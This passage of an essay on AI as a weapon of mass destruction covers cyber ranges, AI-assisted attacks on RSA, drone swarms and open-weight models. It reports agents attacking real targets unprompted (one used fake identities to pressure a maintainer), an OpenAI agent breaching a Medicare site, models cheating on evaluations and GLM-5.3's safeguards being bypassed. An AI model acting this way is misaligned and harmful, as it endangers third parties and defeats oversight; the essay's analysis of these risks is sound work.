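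AISI also uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where an attacker has to get many steps right in a row. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 out of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts.

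Those networks were small, and the model started with access to them. They also had no active defences, a limitation that The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* stresses. The model may do worse against active defences, and AISI does not claim to know how the results carry over to real, defended systems.

AISI also limits how much computing power a model can use on the shorter tasks, so the results understate what a determined attacker could get from the model. But in July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, which could make some scores too high. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the scores probably no longer reflect what the best models can do.

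AISI thinks AI models' skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of getting better at programming and at working independently. If so, a company can't simply leave that skill out of its product. A model could learn to hack without anyone intending it to, whereas a missile has to be deliberately built as a weapon.

The models can also find flaws that people have missed for years. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

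### Breaking old encryption keys

A flaw in a common method of encryption could endanger nearly everyone who uses a computer, not just the users of one program. Common encryption methods are therefore a sensible place to look for a black ball in software.

RSA is one of the most common methods. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working out which two primes produced a given result is extremely hard, and RSA's security depends on that difficulty. An RSA key contains such a result, which has just over 300 digits in a 1024-bit key and more than 600 in the 2048-bit keys that modern systems use. Longer keys take more work to "factor", meaning to recover the primes.

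AI models helped with several results on encryption in 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number. With help from Mythos Preview, another researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Anthropic also reported an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of the standard cipher AES. *What AI Cannot Solve* notes that the HAWK and AES results did not compromise any system in use.

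*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports DeepMind's November 2026 results, in which its AI agents made two kinds of attack on 1024-bit RSA cheaper. DeepMind researchers and two academic cryptographers directed the work.

One attack forges digital signatures, which let a computer check, for example, that a software update really comes from the company that claims to have sent it. The forger gets the signing device to sign billions of specially chosen messages, then combines the results into a valid signature on a message it never signed, all without learning the secret key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes how human researchers had already forged a 1024-bit signature this way.

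*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that two DeepMind agents repeated the forgery in a simulation with less than a third of the computation. The earlier experiment took five months and 1,380 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The agents did it in under four days with 391 core-years, after writing about 33,500 lines of code and running 336 experiments without any human debugging. Most of the reduction came from better code and a better-organized calculation, not from a new way to break RSA.

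Many systems add fixed data, called "padding", to a message before signing it. Experts knew that padding makes forgery harder, but not how much it helps when an attacker can choose what the device signs. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), the agents also found that padding stops helping once the attacker controls about half the block. *DeepMind* estimates that a new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous best when the attacker controls much less, but nobody has run it on numbers large enough to matter in practice.

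The second attack factors many keys of the same length by sharing one large preparatory calculation among them. That preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key in the ordinary way. DeepMind's method would cut the average computation for each additional 1024-bit key about 30-fold compared with earlier methods of this kind, but it too is only theoretical.

At an illustrative price of one cent per core-hour, the forged signature would cost about $34,000. By Antipov's figures, factoring the same key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years, which would cost $44 million to $88 million at the same price. A criminal gang could therefore afford the forgery, but only if it can find a device that still uses a 1024-bit key and will sign about four billion messages of the gang's choosing. American standards stopped allowing new signatures with such keys years ago, and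 the 2048-bit keys in ordinary use remain safe.

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American government bodies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers. The announcements caused some alarm, but outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

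If an AI found an easy method of factoring that broke the encryption everyone relies on, that would be threshold-lowering by the removal test, because people could use the method without any AI once it was written down. The AI would have drawn the ball from the urn. Whether the ball was black would depend on how quickly the world could switch to other encryption, which usually takes years.

### Could a cyberattack devastate civilization?

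NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in June 2017, is probably the most expensive cyberattack on record. It entered computers through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, spread to others by itself, and permanently scrambled their data. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

The world produces about $110 trillion a year, so crossing Bostrom's economic threshold would mean losing more than $550 trillion over a decade, about 55,000 times the damage from NotPetya. His other threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, and cyberattacks have killed very few people. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death the year before. Surely there have been other deaths that nobody has counted, but not millions of them.

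Past attacks don't rule out a much worse one, but there are specific reasons the big ones stopped where they did. One is that victims can reinstall software. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's main victims, rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, which grounded flights and closed clinics around the world. Nearly all of the computers were working again within a week. This was a larger simultaneous failure than any attacker has achieved, and it barely affected the economy.

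Machines also have manual controls. In December 2015 attackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored the power within about six hours.

A much larger disaster would most plausibly come from physical damage to equipment that takes a long time to replace. The Stuxnet program wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 by making them spin at the wrong speeds. Large power transformers often take more than a year to build. If attackers could destroy enough of them in many countries at once, people would lose water pumps, refrigeration and hospitals for months, and many would die.

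No one has come close to doing this, partly because it takes so much skilled work. Every power station is a little different, and Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant. An AI that could do the work of thousands of experts would weaken this protection, but not manual switches, spare transformers, or safety devices with no network connection. How much damage a cyberattack could do therefore depends mostly on how much of our protection comes from attackers' shortage of skilled labour. That is still unknown, and AISI's tests can't settle it because they use undefended ranges.

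An attacker might also use software to set off something more destructive, for example by interfering with nuclear warning systems or opening a laboratory's freezers. Such an attack could certainly reach Bostrom's threshold, but the warheads or germs would do the killing, so this would be another case of threshold-lowering.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Ten attacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the threshold for losses. Bostrom's threshold for deaths is 1,200 times higher than the survey's. The category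 combines cyberattacks with biological and autonomous weapons, so the survey has no separate figure for cyberattacks.

### When both sides have the same models

Defenders can also ask a model to look for flaws, and they have the advantage that they have the source code, can test as often as they like, and can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the evidence from the spying campaign. AISI notes that defenders report significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

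*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In its simple model of attacks on software, extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. An even simpler version, with invented numbers, shows why.

Suppose a program has ten flaws. Attackers find each one with probability $a$, and defenders find and fix each one in time with probability $d$. An attacker can use a given flaw only if the attackers have found it and the defenders haven't fixed it, which has probability $a(1-d)$. The chance that at least one of the ten is usable is

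$$1 - \bigl(1 - a(1-d)\bigr)^{10}.$$

If both sides use equally good models, $a$ and $d$ rise together:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When attackers and defenders are both weak, better tools mostly uncover flaws that the other side doesn't know about. The dangerous period comes between that stage and the one where both are very strong and defenders have already found nearly every flaw. Nobody knows where today's software belongs in this table, but the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD suggests that even careful people had not come close to the bottom row.

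The weak point in this hopeful argument is that defenders must also fix the flaws they find. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The victims hadn't installed the fix. If attackers and defenders both find every flaw, but the defenders' customers install only 80% of the fixes in time, then $a = 1$, $d = 0.8$ and the chance of a usable flaw is 89%. Smarter models won't lower that figure unless they also get the fixes installed. Hospitals and power companies are often slow to install fixes because they can't easily switch off their machines.

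Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that defenders could start first. This head start is likely to be short, because AISI estimated that in mid-2026 open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Defenders may also fail to use it, as many of WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch released two months before the attack.

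AI-run cyberattacks seem to be a real weapon that many people may be able to use, but they seem unlikely to end civilization. A digital worm, like a biological virus, copies itself without further work by the attacker, but victims can restore most of what it destroys from backups. This judgement would have to change if attackers learned to do lasting physical damage on a large scale.

### Three people and ten million drones

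Unlike malware, armed drones do permanent damage but don't copy themselves. In Stuart Russell's scenario, three people use three trucks to release nearly ten million tiny explosive quadcopters on New York, and 5 to 10% of the quadcopters find a victim.

The packing estimate is roughly right. A large American trailer has a volume of about 110 cubic metres, so three million drones would have 37 cubic centimetres each, enough for something an inch across. Weight is a tighter limit, because a truck can carry roughly 20 tonnes, or less than 7 grams per drone. A toy quadcopter four centimetres wide weighs about 12 grams and flies for a few minutes, even without an explosive or a computer that can recognize a face. The trucks might therefore hold half as many drones as Russell says, or fewer, but the character of the attack would be the same.

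Getting the drones is a bigger problem. Russell says that the attackers could order them from a manufacturer in China. Ten million drones would need 10 to 20 tonnes of explosive, divided into ten million precisely shaped charges, which three people could not make and fit in a garage. Russell answers that manufacturers will be producing such drones by the million and selling them as they now sell guns. That would make the attack much easier, but governments would first have to allow it, and they have a far better chance of controlling a trade in armed drones than a trade in glass and batteries.

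### What the war in Ukraine tells us

The most useful evidence on price and accuracy comes from Ukraine, where both armies use small drones in large numbers. The usual type is the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using its camera feed and crashes into the target. It costs around $400 and carries far more explosive than Russell's drone. Ukrainian officials said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024.

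Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Radio jamming is a major cause. Russell's hit rate of 5 to 10% is therefore not absurdly high, although Ukraine's drones had trained pilots. Civilians in New York would have no jammers, but they could shelter indoors.

AI can help drones hit their targets despite jamming. The pilot selects a target, and software on the drone guides it through the last few hundred metres even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance can raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The software is cheap, and attackers could copy it. But a person still decides whom to attack, and each drone hits at most one target.

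The number of people killed is roughly

$$\text{deaths} = \frac{B}{c} \times h \times k,$$

where $B$ is the attackers' budget, $c$ is the price of a drone, $h$ is the fraction that hit someone and $k$ is the number killed by each hit. AI can raise $h$, but never above 1. After that, killing twice as many people means buying twice as many drones. With $k = 1$, as in Russell's scenario, reaching 1.2 billion deaths would cost the following amounts:

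| Price per drone | Cost if 10% hit someone | Cost if 80% hit someone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $12 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $10 | $120 billion | $15 billion |
| $400 | $4.8 trillion | $600 billion |

The top right corner is worrying because a very rich individual could pay $1.5 billion. But that figure assumes that drones cost a dollar each, victims don't take shelter and there is no defence, even though the attack would have to cover much of the planet. It also requires 1.5 billion drones, more than the number of smartphones shipped worldwide in a year. At a hit rate of 10%, attackers would need 12 billion drones, which would take Ukraine over 5,000 years to produce at its 2024 rate. No terrorist group could buy that many without anyone noticing.

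The closest real-world parallel to Russell's trucks is a June 2025 operation in which Ukraine's security service hid 117 cheap drones in trucks, parked the trucks near air bases deep inside Russia and launched the drones at expensive bombers. The operation took this state agency about a year and a half to prepare. President Zelensky said that it used as many pilots as drones, although software could take over if the signal failed.

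Fully autonomous attacks on people are much less well documented. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone that can attack without a link to an operator, but the panel didn't establish that one had killed anybody in that mode. Armed groups have used piloted drones in modest numbers. The Islamic State dropped grenades from them, and Hamas used them against Israeli watchtowers in October 2023. Small teams are now trying to build autonomous ones. For example, the Russian freelancers used Claude to design a swarm that could choose its own human targets, though they had got only as far as simulations and circuit boards.

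### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones and terrorism, argues in *Meet the Future Weapon of Mass Destruction, the Drone Swarm* (2021) that armed swarms operating without human control are weapons of mass destruction. He writes that they could kill tens of thousands of people, as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did, and that they can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

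That seems a reasonable use of the term, and it may be a good basis for a treaty, but it doesn't make a swarm a black ball. Tens of thousands of deaths would be terrible, but that is less than one ten-thousandth of Bostrom's 1.2 billion. Swarms could still resemble his city-destroying bombs, where the danger came from hundreds of separate attackers, but only if hundreds of groups each obtained millions of drones.

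In *Could Slaughterbots Wipe Out Humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger think drones could do so only if several conditions were met at once, including drones that cost less than a dollar each, defences that lag behind and armies that build swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians. The top row of the table uses their figure of a dollar per drone, at which the total cost becomes affordable. They conclude that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but could contribute to the collapse of civilization in a new world war.

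All this fits the result of the two tests on Russell's scenario, that AI can replace the pilots but not the munitions. (An AI agent that hijacked armed drones would pass the AI-alone test, but somebody would first have had to build and arm them.) AI therefore helps most those who can already buy munitions by the million, which at present means states.

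## Does the distinction hold when AI agents do the whole job?

Suppose an AI designs a virus, orders the DNA, hires a laboratory and arranges the release, while the attacker does little more than pay the bills. It seems odd to describe this as making a weapon easier to use, because the AI has done the work that the attacker would otherwise need people to do. This is the main objection to drawing the distinction at all.

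Agents that do the whole job are mostly a problem for the AI-alone test, which leaves the attacker with only the AI, a computer and a network connection. Through that connection, an agent can reach companies that synthesize DNA, laboratories that run experiments for a fee and couriers who deliver the results. If it could deal with all of them by itself, the attacker could still cause mass harm, and the AI would count as the weapon. The removal test would give the opposite result, because deleting the AI makes no difference once the virus is in a flask.

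### From answering questions to a one-line instruction

Whether this is a practical problem yet depends on how much of the work AI can do. The cases fit on a rough scale:

| What the AI does | What the person still does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Designs, builds and uses the weapon | The Palm Springs bomber's research on explosives |
| Designs | Builds, tests and uses the weapon | Guidance software for rockets in Yemen |
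| Operates equipment or software | Supplies the tools and approves the main steps | The Chinese spying campaign of 2025 |
| Pursues a goal from a short instruction | Chooses the goal | An OpenAI agent that broke into a government website while researching medical spending |

The example in the bottom row took place entirely on computers. There seems to be no public report of an agent producing a physical weapon from a one-line instruction.

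The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to which side of the distinction a case falls on. Claude did most of the hands-on work in the spying campaign, but the attackers still needed skill to direct it. Similarly, if an agent did nine tenths of the work on a virus and a novice had to do the rest in a laboratory, the project would still usually fail.

### An attack without accomplices

Besides supplying skill, an AI workforce would remove the need to recruit many people. AI Impacts points out that this need has held back projects most people would refuse to join, such as a plan to kill a large part of humanity. If AI lets very few people carry out large projects, such plans become easier and one of them is more likely to succeed.

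A simple model with invented numbers shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away, by going to the police or by being careless. With $n$ accomplices, the chance that the plot stays secret is $0.95^n$, which is about 8% for 50 accomplices, 77% for five and 100% for none.

In this model, most of the protection disappears well before AI can do the whole job. Replacing 45 of the 50 accomplices makes the plot ten times as likely to stay secret, while replacing the last five raises that likelihood by less than a third. Recruitment also gets easier as the plot needs fewer accomplices. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a city of ten million has about ten of them, and they have no safe way to find each other.

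The need for willing helpers has never been a perfect safeguard, however, because people can help without knowing what they are working on. According to Nielsen, most members of Aum Shinrikyo didn't know about its weapons programmes. Most Manhattan Project workers didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. Governments can also order large staffs to do terrible things, so a shortage of volunteers has mainly held back small groups.

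AI can also bring a new safeguard. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record what its customers ask for and refuse to serve them. The rocket builders in Yemen lost their accounts this way. In this respect, relying on a commercial AI is riskier for an attacker than relying on a loyal cousin, although an attacker who runs a model privately avoids this risk.

In 2026, AI could replace most of the accomplices in a cyberattack, but there is much less evidence that it could do so in biology. A model has programmed a robot to carry out one routine DNA assembly, but GPT-6 Astra got most of its plans for DNA work wrong in October. A plotter who relied on it would still need an expert accomplice to recognize the bad plans.

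These limits may not last long. But an attacker with today's agents would still need people in the laboratory, willing or deceived.

### Recipes for ruin

A sufficiently capable AI might also find an easier way to cause the same destruction that doesn't require much of a workforce. Nielsen worries that AI could find such a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to cause mass death. Nobody knows of one yet, but Nielsen suggests some candidates.

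One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones. Some scientists think these bacteria would go unrecognized by immune systems and spread unchecked through the living world. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly stopped for this reason.

Another candidate is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a way to make one "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". At least two people later produced plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get. Nielsen doesn't think such bombs would threaten human existence directly, but he fears they could set off a larger nuclear war.

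Nielsen argues that the world could still be in great danger even if developers learned to make every superintelligent system do exactly what its owner wants. A deeper understanding of nature brings both benefits and dangers. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to much of modern molecular biology and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Armies, companies and open-source groups will disagree about which discoveries an AI should withhold, and the methods that make one model cautious can also help people build a less cautious one. Unless a single organization dominates the world, many superintelligent systems will exist, and their owners will want different things.

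He compares control to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who trains only their arms won't reach the Olympics. He also thinks work on controlling AI may have made matters worse. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, and its success helped start the race to build more powerful systems.

A recipe for ruin would count as threshold-lowering under the removal test even if AI did all the work of discovering it, as would an easy method of breaking encryption. People could share the recipe like any other text, which makes it worse, in one way, than an agent that someone could switch off.

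One reader replied to Nielsen's essay that developers could train a superintelligence not to create technologies faster than human institutions can cope with them. People have often seen such dangers early. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror life before anyone has made it. A superintelligence should be at least as good at spotting them early.

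The danger would probably be foreseeable, but foresight doesn't guarantee restraint. Szilard saw the danger of nuclear weapons in 1933, and the United States still dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. The proposal works only if everyone who builds such an AI gives it the same principle, and Nielsen doubts they will cooperate that way.

Another reader thought that better institutions and defences would protect people only temporarily, while a superintelligence with the right values could do so permanently. Someone else replied that the superintelligence would have to push existing governments aside, and that they would resist.

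A more modest reply to Nielsen is that control may not decide whether superintelligence is dangerous, but it seems to matter a great deal for what to do about the danger. If people can control such systems, governments can try to agree on who builds them and how. If people can't control them, such an agreement won't be enough, and the case for not building them is much stronger. Nielsen accepts that control might be helpful, and his argument shows that it isn't sufficient.

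Another objection was that AI could kill people without a recipe. If people had put it in charge of enough robots and infrastructure, it could cut off their food, water and power. This would require control of much of the economy, so it isn't cheap or simple in Nielsen's sense. It also wouldn't require a human attacker.

### Harm that nobody ordered

No AI has done anything on that scale, but agents have attacked real targets without being told to. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The testers had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test that targeted real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the tenth involved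 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it. UK AISI staff stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering this. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it considers that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

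One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, a small example of AI supplying its own accomplices. But the attack still depended on deceiving a human, and the deception failed.

Nobody had asked the agent to do any of this or specifically forbidden it. UK AISI concludes that the agent was trying to finish its assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, but the agent also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

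In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in a simulation with no internet access. They included up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. After the researchers added a note saying not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

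Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two never did. These figures are hard to apply to the real world. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning, correctly, that the results it saw were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their behaviour.

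According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the other incident began when somebody gave an internal OpenAI agent the much more ordinary task of researching medical spending. On 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

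OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the company took "way too long". He also said the website held non-sensitive information and that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed any personal data.

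Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious. This suggests that such behaviour is uncommon, but in most of those records the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. In AISI's test, where the opportunity existed, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs.

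### Is it a weapon if nobody is attacking?

The result of the question about medical spending was closer to an accident than to the use of a weapon. It resembles Bostrom's "surprising strangelets", in which well-meaning people set off a danger they didn't know about. However, an agent that can break into a website while doing research can presumably also do it for someone who wants a break-in. The incidents are therefore evidence about what AI could do as a weapon, even though nobody was using it as one. What it has done so far is fairly minor.

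Accidents of this kind don't depend on the apocalyptic residual, so a small $p$ in the formula $N \times p \times D$ doesn't make them rarer. If an agent can do harm while carrying out a harmless request, the number of accidents depends on how often agents run and how often they go wrong. Suppose one run in a hundred million causes serious damage (an invented rate). A billion runs would then cause about ten such events even if every user meant well, so screening customers for bad intentions wouldn't prevent them.

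The agents also don't seem to have had destructive aims of their own. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it complete the task, although they say this is difficult to establish. An AI that pursued its own aims would be even less like a weapon, because it would choose the targets itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) accordingly lists loss of control separately from misuse. Its definition of misuse covers accidental harm by "incautious" people as well as deliberate attacks, so an incident like the Medicare breach could count as misuse if the developer had been careless.

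People can also deliberately blur the line between harm they order and harm they don't. Henry II of England is supposed to have complained about the Archbishop of Canterbury in front of his knights, four of whom then killed him. Someone who gives an agent a goal, expects it to break the law and prefers not to ask how is in much the same position as Henry. If that person wants the harm, it seems fair to call the agent a weapon, even without an explicit order.

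### Releasing an AI on purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues count the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as a danger in its own right. Someone can use these agents as a weapon without controlling them, just as an arsonist can use a forest fire as a weapon without being able to steer it.

In 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits with the myxoma virus to clear his estate of rabbits. The virus escaped and killed most of the wild rabbits in France within a few years. The deaths beyond his estate were an accident, but the virus was a weapon against the rabbits on his own land because he wanted to kill them. He didn't need to control it after releasing it.

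By the same reasoning, a nihilist who releases an AI with instructions to do as much harm as possible is using it as a weapon, while someone who releases the same AI because they believe it deserves to be free is being reckless. The harm to victims may be the same in both cases.

An uncontrolled AI, like a plague that kills billions, would be useless to extortionists and most states, so $p$ would be small. But a single release might be enough if the AI were sufficiently capable.

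Today's agents may not be able to keep running after they are released. They would need computers to run on, and their victims would be trying to shut them down. The July test provides little evidence either way, because none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

### What still separates the two readings

For the attacker, the two readings could eventually become almost the same. Whether the damage comes from hacking or from a virus, the attacker would supply a goal, some money and access to an agent, and $N$ would be the number of people who have all three. Skill and willing accomplices would no longer matter much.

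The distinction would still hold for anyone trying to stop an attack. An agent told to do as much harm as it can might hack hospitals and banks while ordering DNA and hiring a laboratory to make a virus. A DNA company could block the biological attack by refusing the order, but that wouldn't stop the hacking. Shutting down every copy of the agent would stop both attacks if it happened before anyone released the virus. After a release, shutting down the agent would still end the hacking, but people would need vaccines and quarantines to stop the virus.

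## Who can obtain the capability, and can it be taken back?

Shutting down every copy of an agent is possible only if somebody controls every copy. The developer of a closed model controls every copy because the weights stay on computers it runs. Nobody controls every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the number of people who could misuse AI depends heavily on how capable open-weight models are.

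### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models, going back to Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, were also two to six months behind when released.

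Estimates of how far open models lag depend partly on the test. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. This may be because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. If so, the public scores understate the gap.

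Most recent estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a combined index of cyber tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, based on tests on three simulated networks with better security than the institute's earlier ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the gap was about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

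AISI cautions that its cyber results don't carry over to other abilities, so they don't tell us the lag in biology.

Even if the lag between closed and open models stays the same, the danger rises as closed models improve, because whatever they can do now will be available to download a few months later without the developer's safeguards.

Downloading a model is free, but running it costs money. Ergo's roughly 1.1 trillion parameters would fit on a portable drive at one byte each, but using them takes a server full of specialized chips, which most people would rent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, has the best price comparison for cyberattacks. One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro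 didn't get as far. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. But GLM-5.2 was only two and a half times cheaper than Opus 4.6, so prices don't fall at a regular rate. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

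### Holding the best models back

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organizations that apply for access. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

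The public version relies on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for danger. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the first Fable model passed certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, along with some attempts at "distillation", which means training a copy on another model's answers. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who finds a small gap in the filter should then get only harmless answers, but honest users get more refusals.

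A company can also withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everybody. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the incident was minor, but if its test was sound, other models still had the ability that worried the government after it withdrew Fable 5.

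On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, which weren't yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause applies only to Anthropic's models.

In April, Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start that lasted about four months. They used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete cyberattacks by itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. None of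 these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. But as critics told Baptista and Chen, such protections are harder to enforce after people have downloaded a model. Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening. Z.ai argues that small security teams and free-software developers need these tools too, and that a few companies shouldn't decide who gets them. That is a fair objection to restricted release, since free-software developers maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on.

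Some sceptics doubt that the restrictions were necessary. According to Epoch AI, they point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still block requests and ban users.

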